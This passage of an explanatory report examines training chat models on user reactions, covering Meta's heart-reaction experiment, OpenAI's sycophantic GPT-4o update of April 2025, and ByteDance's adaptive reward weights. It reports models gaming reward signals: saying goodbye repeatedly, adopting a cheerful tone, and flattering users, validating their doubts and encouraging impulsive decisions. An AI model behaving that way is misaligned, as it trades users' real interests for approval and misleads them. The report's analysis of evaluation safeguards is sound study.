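$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{1-p_{\text{real}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9}$$

Here $p$ is the raw output. If $p$ is 0.5, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the second is 0.0090, so the real probability is about 0.9%. A raw output of 0.9 corresponds to 7.5%.

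The correction assumes that the raw outputs are calibrated to the training data, and that the training data differ from real traffic only in the proportion of hearts. This means the training messages with hearts must be typical of all messages with hearts, and likewise for those without. If the messages with hearts had been sampled mainly from long conversations, for example, the formula would give wrong answers.

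Rescaling can change which of two policies has the higher average score, even though it never changes the order of two individual answers. A policy whose answers all score 0.5 has a higher raw average than one whose answers score 0.9 half the time and 0.05 the other half. After rescaling, the first averages 0.9% and the second 3.8%. Han and colleagues report averages of around 0.02, far above the true rate of 0.001, so their scores appear not to have been rescaled.

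#### Ten models that had not learned to earn hearts

Before using the score for training, the researchers checked whether it could predict how users would react to a new model. They calculated the average score of ten candidate models, none directly optimised for hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when users tried the models.

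With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block any release that would reduce hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They found some other signals much harder to predict, especially long-term ones such as retention.

### What happened when Meta trained on the score

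Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used a method adapted from Meta's Mixture of Judges, training on the best of four answers to each prompt with a KL penalty. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but the weight on the reaction score was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, a design known as an A/B test, and collected at least a million prompts for each:

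| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on reaction score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average reaction score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live heart reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

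#### How certain the gains are

At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts. The moderate version would receive about 1,097 and the aggressive one about 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain is 0.00073 to 0.0187 percentage points, or roughly 1% to 19% of the baseline rate. For the aggressive version's gain, it is 0.0187 to 0.0374 points, or roughly 19% to 37%.

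These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users, not prompts, and one user can send many prompts. Someone who likes giving hearts will give several, so a million prompts contain less information than a million separate people would. If this clustering increased the variance by 17%, the interval for the moderate gain would include zero. The aggressive gain would remain significant until the variance was about nine times as large.

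#### What was lost

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages have no clear meaning, because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry loss and the zero of its scale is arbitrary. The falls of 0.07 and 0.25 points are easier to interpret. Under the helpfulness model, a gap of 0.25 means that the aggressive version's answer has about a 44% chance of beating the baseline's.

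The researchers attribute the fall to a limit on how much a policy can be optimised, so that optimising it more for hearts leaves less room to optimise it for helpfulness. Some of the fall may therefore not be due to hearts being a bad target, since an unrelated reward, such as one for writing limericks, might have had a similar effect.

The change in behaviour is harder to explain that way. Users often give a heart as a friendly end to a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Compared with the baseline, both versions trained on hearts used the word more and ended answers with a follow-up question about half as often. In one conversation, the aggressive version replied to gibberish by saying goodbye over and over. The researchers didn't see the moderate version repeat itself like this.

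But saying "bye" can't account for most of the extra hearts. If messages containing the word still earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total, not 28%. The rest probably came mainly from tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where many people may have wanted a warmer answer.

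#### A good prediction of a worse signal

The reaction score still predicted hearts well after models were trained on it. It rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and both increases lie within the confidence intervals for the live gains. A developer who checked only this would have found nothing wrong.

The weaker link was between hearts and good answers. In an invented example, half of a policy's answers are good, and users give hearts to 0.15% of good answers and 0.05% of poor ones, or 0.10% overall. A new policy adds a warm farewell to every answer, which doubles both rates, but only 40% of its answers are good. Its heart rate is 2 × (0.4 × 0.15% + 0.6 × 0.05%) = 0.18%. A perfect reaction model would predict this increase exactly, even though fewer of the answers are good.

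Meta's test fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. The evidence that answers got worse comes from another reward model, counts of particular phrases and researchers reading conversations. Han and colleagues didn't report asking users how satisfied they were or measuring whether more of them stayed. They present hearts only as a practical stand-in for satisfaction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

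On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, then the default model. The update had won OpenAI's user tests, but it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's main account of the failure is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

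OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Adding any signal to the total reduces the influence of the others, even if their weights stay the same.

#### Favourable tests and uneasy testers

The update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests and in a small A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that several candidate versions reached the A/B test. Four employees told them that users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

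Staff who tried the model by hand were less happy. Some expert testers told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between good numbers and a few people's impressions. It chose the numbers, and later called that "the wrong call".

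OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the fuller account, it also promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- add tests for sycophancy;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
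- let some users volunteer to try models early;
- explain known limitations when it announces an update.

Neither statement includes a promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

#### What OpenAI has not shown about the cause

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the changes "may have played a part" in the shift toward flattery, and that user feedback "likely" amplified it. This doesn't prove that training on thumbs-up makes models flatter people. The company published neither the weights nor the A/B results, and it didn't describe training the same model without the thumbs signal, the obvious way to isolate its effect.

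Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that teams inside OpenAI found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but they don't describe the evidence for it. They also report that the March version OpenAI restored was too flattering as well, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, implied in a post about "the last couple of" updates. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't have caused the problem in March. The signal probably made an existing tendency to flatter worse, by an unknown amount.

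The *Science* experiments on flattery suggest a likely mechanism, but no controlled experiment connects it to this update.

#### Outside criticism

In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former US government technologists criticised OpenAI for publishing only high-level summaries of its fixes and not arranging independent checks. They asked who had approved the update, which safety metrics OpenAI used internally, how the update had scored on them and what score would have stopped the release. They also pointed to cuts in safety staff and testing time over the previous year, though the timing alone does not show that the cuts led to the failure. In a later document, Georgetown Law (2025) proposed audits, independent evaluation and public disclosure as remedies.

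Without the A/B results, outsiders can't tell how much users liked the flattering version, or whether their ratings were already falling by the end of the test.

#### What OpenAI has reported since

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the company gave answers a separate score for sycophancy and used it as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, measured sycophancy fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests with real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

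The live figures are the better evidence because they come from conversations that OpenAI hadn't chosen in advance. But if the grader that measured the improvement resembled the one that supplied the reward, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that grader detects as flattery, and the figures would leave out any subtler flattery.

Some users disliked the reduction in flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users who found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some of its remaining users protested. Fortune (2026) put the number of remaining users at about 100,000 a day, or 0.1% of users. This group is small and unusually attached, but its reaction shows that improving one score can make some people less satisfied.

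A reward for style caused a stranger failure. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins far more than before. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced this to a reward used in training an optional "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of those that mentioned goblins, and further training spread the pattern to other modes. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but training of GPT-5.5 had already begun. So a faulty score can affect answers well outside the setting where developers apply it.

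OpenAI now also tries to predict such problems by giving a new model the opening parts of old conversations and checking what it writes next. It tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The Decoder reported that, for GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at real usage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that they predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method can show that a model has become more flattering, but not how users would respond, because the people in those conversations were answering an older model.

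### ByteDance's trial of adaptive weights

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, left user reactions out of the reward. In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models for telephone sales to Douyin users and for answering customers' questions. A language model scored each answer on criteria such as naturalness, consistency with the user's details, faithfulness to the conversation and coverage of what the user needed. Another score measured overlap with a human agent's reply.

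The weights change during training. For each reward, the method estimates the size of its gradient, meaning how strongly that reward would change the model's parameters. It then ranks the rewards from strongest to weakest and sets

$$\lambda_j = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}(j) - 1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of rewards. With five rewards, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A criterion on which all the answers score alike has little gradient and so gets little weight. But the rule also favours whichever reward already pulls hardest, and a noisy reward can pull hard too.

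The model also had to get facts right, such as a customer's credit limit or the interest on a loan. Adding a reward for accuracy to the other rewards worsened both accuracy and writing and made training less stable. Li and colleagues instead trained the model on these facts first, then used the result as the starting model for the KL penalty, which discouraged the policy from drifting away from what it had learned.

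#### Sales and satisfaction

ByteDance tested the system on live users for 14 days:

| Job | What the old system did | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales calls | Followed a script | Users who completed a transaction or other action that day | +16.53% |
| Sales calls | Followed a script | The same, among users who were reached | +30.09% |
| Customer service | Retrieved stored answers | Satisfaction, from a pop-up rating | +1.12% |
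| Customer service | Retrieved stored answers | Conversations passed to a human agent | −1.83% |

The large numbers measure sales. A customer may accept an offer because they are pleased with it or because they gave in to a persuasive caller. The offers involved credit limits and interest rates, and a customer who regrets a loan a month later still counts as a success.

A second sales experiment included people whom nobody called. Compared with that group, the system produced about 60% as many extra sales as human agents did, and its overall conversion rate was 89% of theirs. It follows that people who got no call converted at about 73% of the human agents' rate. Most of the buyers would therefore have bought anyway, and a call from the system raised conversion by about 23%.

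The satisfaction result is much smaller, and Li and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. It also depends on which users answered the pop-up. The fall in conversations passed to human agents also suggests that satisfaction rose, but some users may have given up. The results don't show that the same training improved sales more than satisfaction, because the two jobs had different models, users and old systems.

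The trial also doesn't show that adaptive weights helped. In both jobs, ByteDance switched from a system that chose from prepared material to a language model that writes its own answers, which could explain the whole improvement. The only test of the weights was offline, where removing them lowered the naturalness score on sales dialogues from 1.65 to 0.97 and the reasoning score from 1.55 to 1.44. A language model gave these scores using the same criteria as in training, though its scores agreed fairly well with those of professional raters (a rank correlation of 0.77).

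### Safeguards and the evidence for them

#### New ratings for every new policy

The main evidence for collecting new ratings is Landesberg and Narayan's finding that a calibration map can badly overrate an unfamiliar policy. But in Meta's test, the reaction model predicted heart reactions well even for policies trained to earn them, so more heart data would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI had new ratings from its A/B test, and they favoured the flattering model.

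New ratings are therefore most useful when they measure something the reward doesn't, such as whether the user got what they needed. A survey can also require far less data than counting rare reactions. A developer needs about 1,500 survey replies per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 60% to 65%. Detecting a 10% increase in hearts, from 0.10% to 0.11% of messages, with the same probability takes about 1.6 million messages per policy, even if they are all independent.

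#### A floor on helpfulness

Meta scored each training answer with only one of its three reward models, because each had its own set of prompts. An unnecessary goodbye in an answer scored for heart reactions therefore carried no helpfulness penalty. Han and colleagues suggest counting the reaction score only when an answer also scores high for helpfulness. They expect this to allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage one otherwise.

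They didn't test the idea. The closest evidence is from mathematics, where rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct raised accuracy. But a program can check a mathematical answer, while a helpfulness model can be wrong or biased. The minimum helpfulness score would also have to apply to each answer, not just to the average. In Meta's test, a minimum average of 1.4 would have rejected the aggressive version but passed the moderate one, which said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline.

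#### Measures kept out of training

In both the Meta and OpenAI cases, the first signs of trouble came from checks that the policy hadn't trained on. Meta's researchers read conversations and counted goodbyes, and OpenAI's testers noticed an odd tone. This is good evidence that such checks can find problems that rewards and user reactions miss, but two cases can't show how often the checks miss problems or raise false alarms.

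A check also has to be able to stop a release. OpenAI's testers had doubts before the launch, but the company overruled them because it had no agreed way to weigh their impressions against the A/B test. Developers can avoid this by deciding beforehand what result would block a release. They also need to replace a measure once they start training on it. OpenAI's sycophancy score became a reward for GPT-5, so a separate test, preferably with human judges, would give better evidence of whether flattery has declined.

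#### Longer follow-up

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction without specifying how to measure it. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes the aim as users leaving with what they came for, but the company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are easy to count, but counting them would not have prevented the April release, because users were more likely to come back to the flattering version.

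Frequent visits also do not mean that people are better off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. In either case, visit counts cannot replace a delayed survey.
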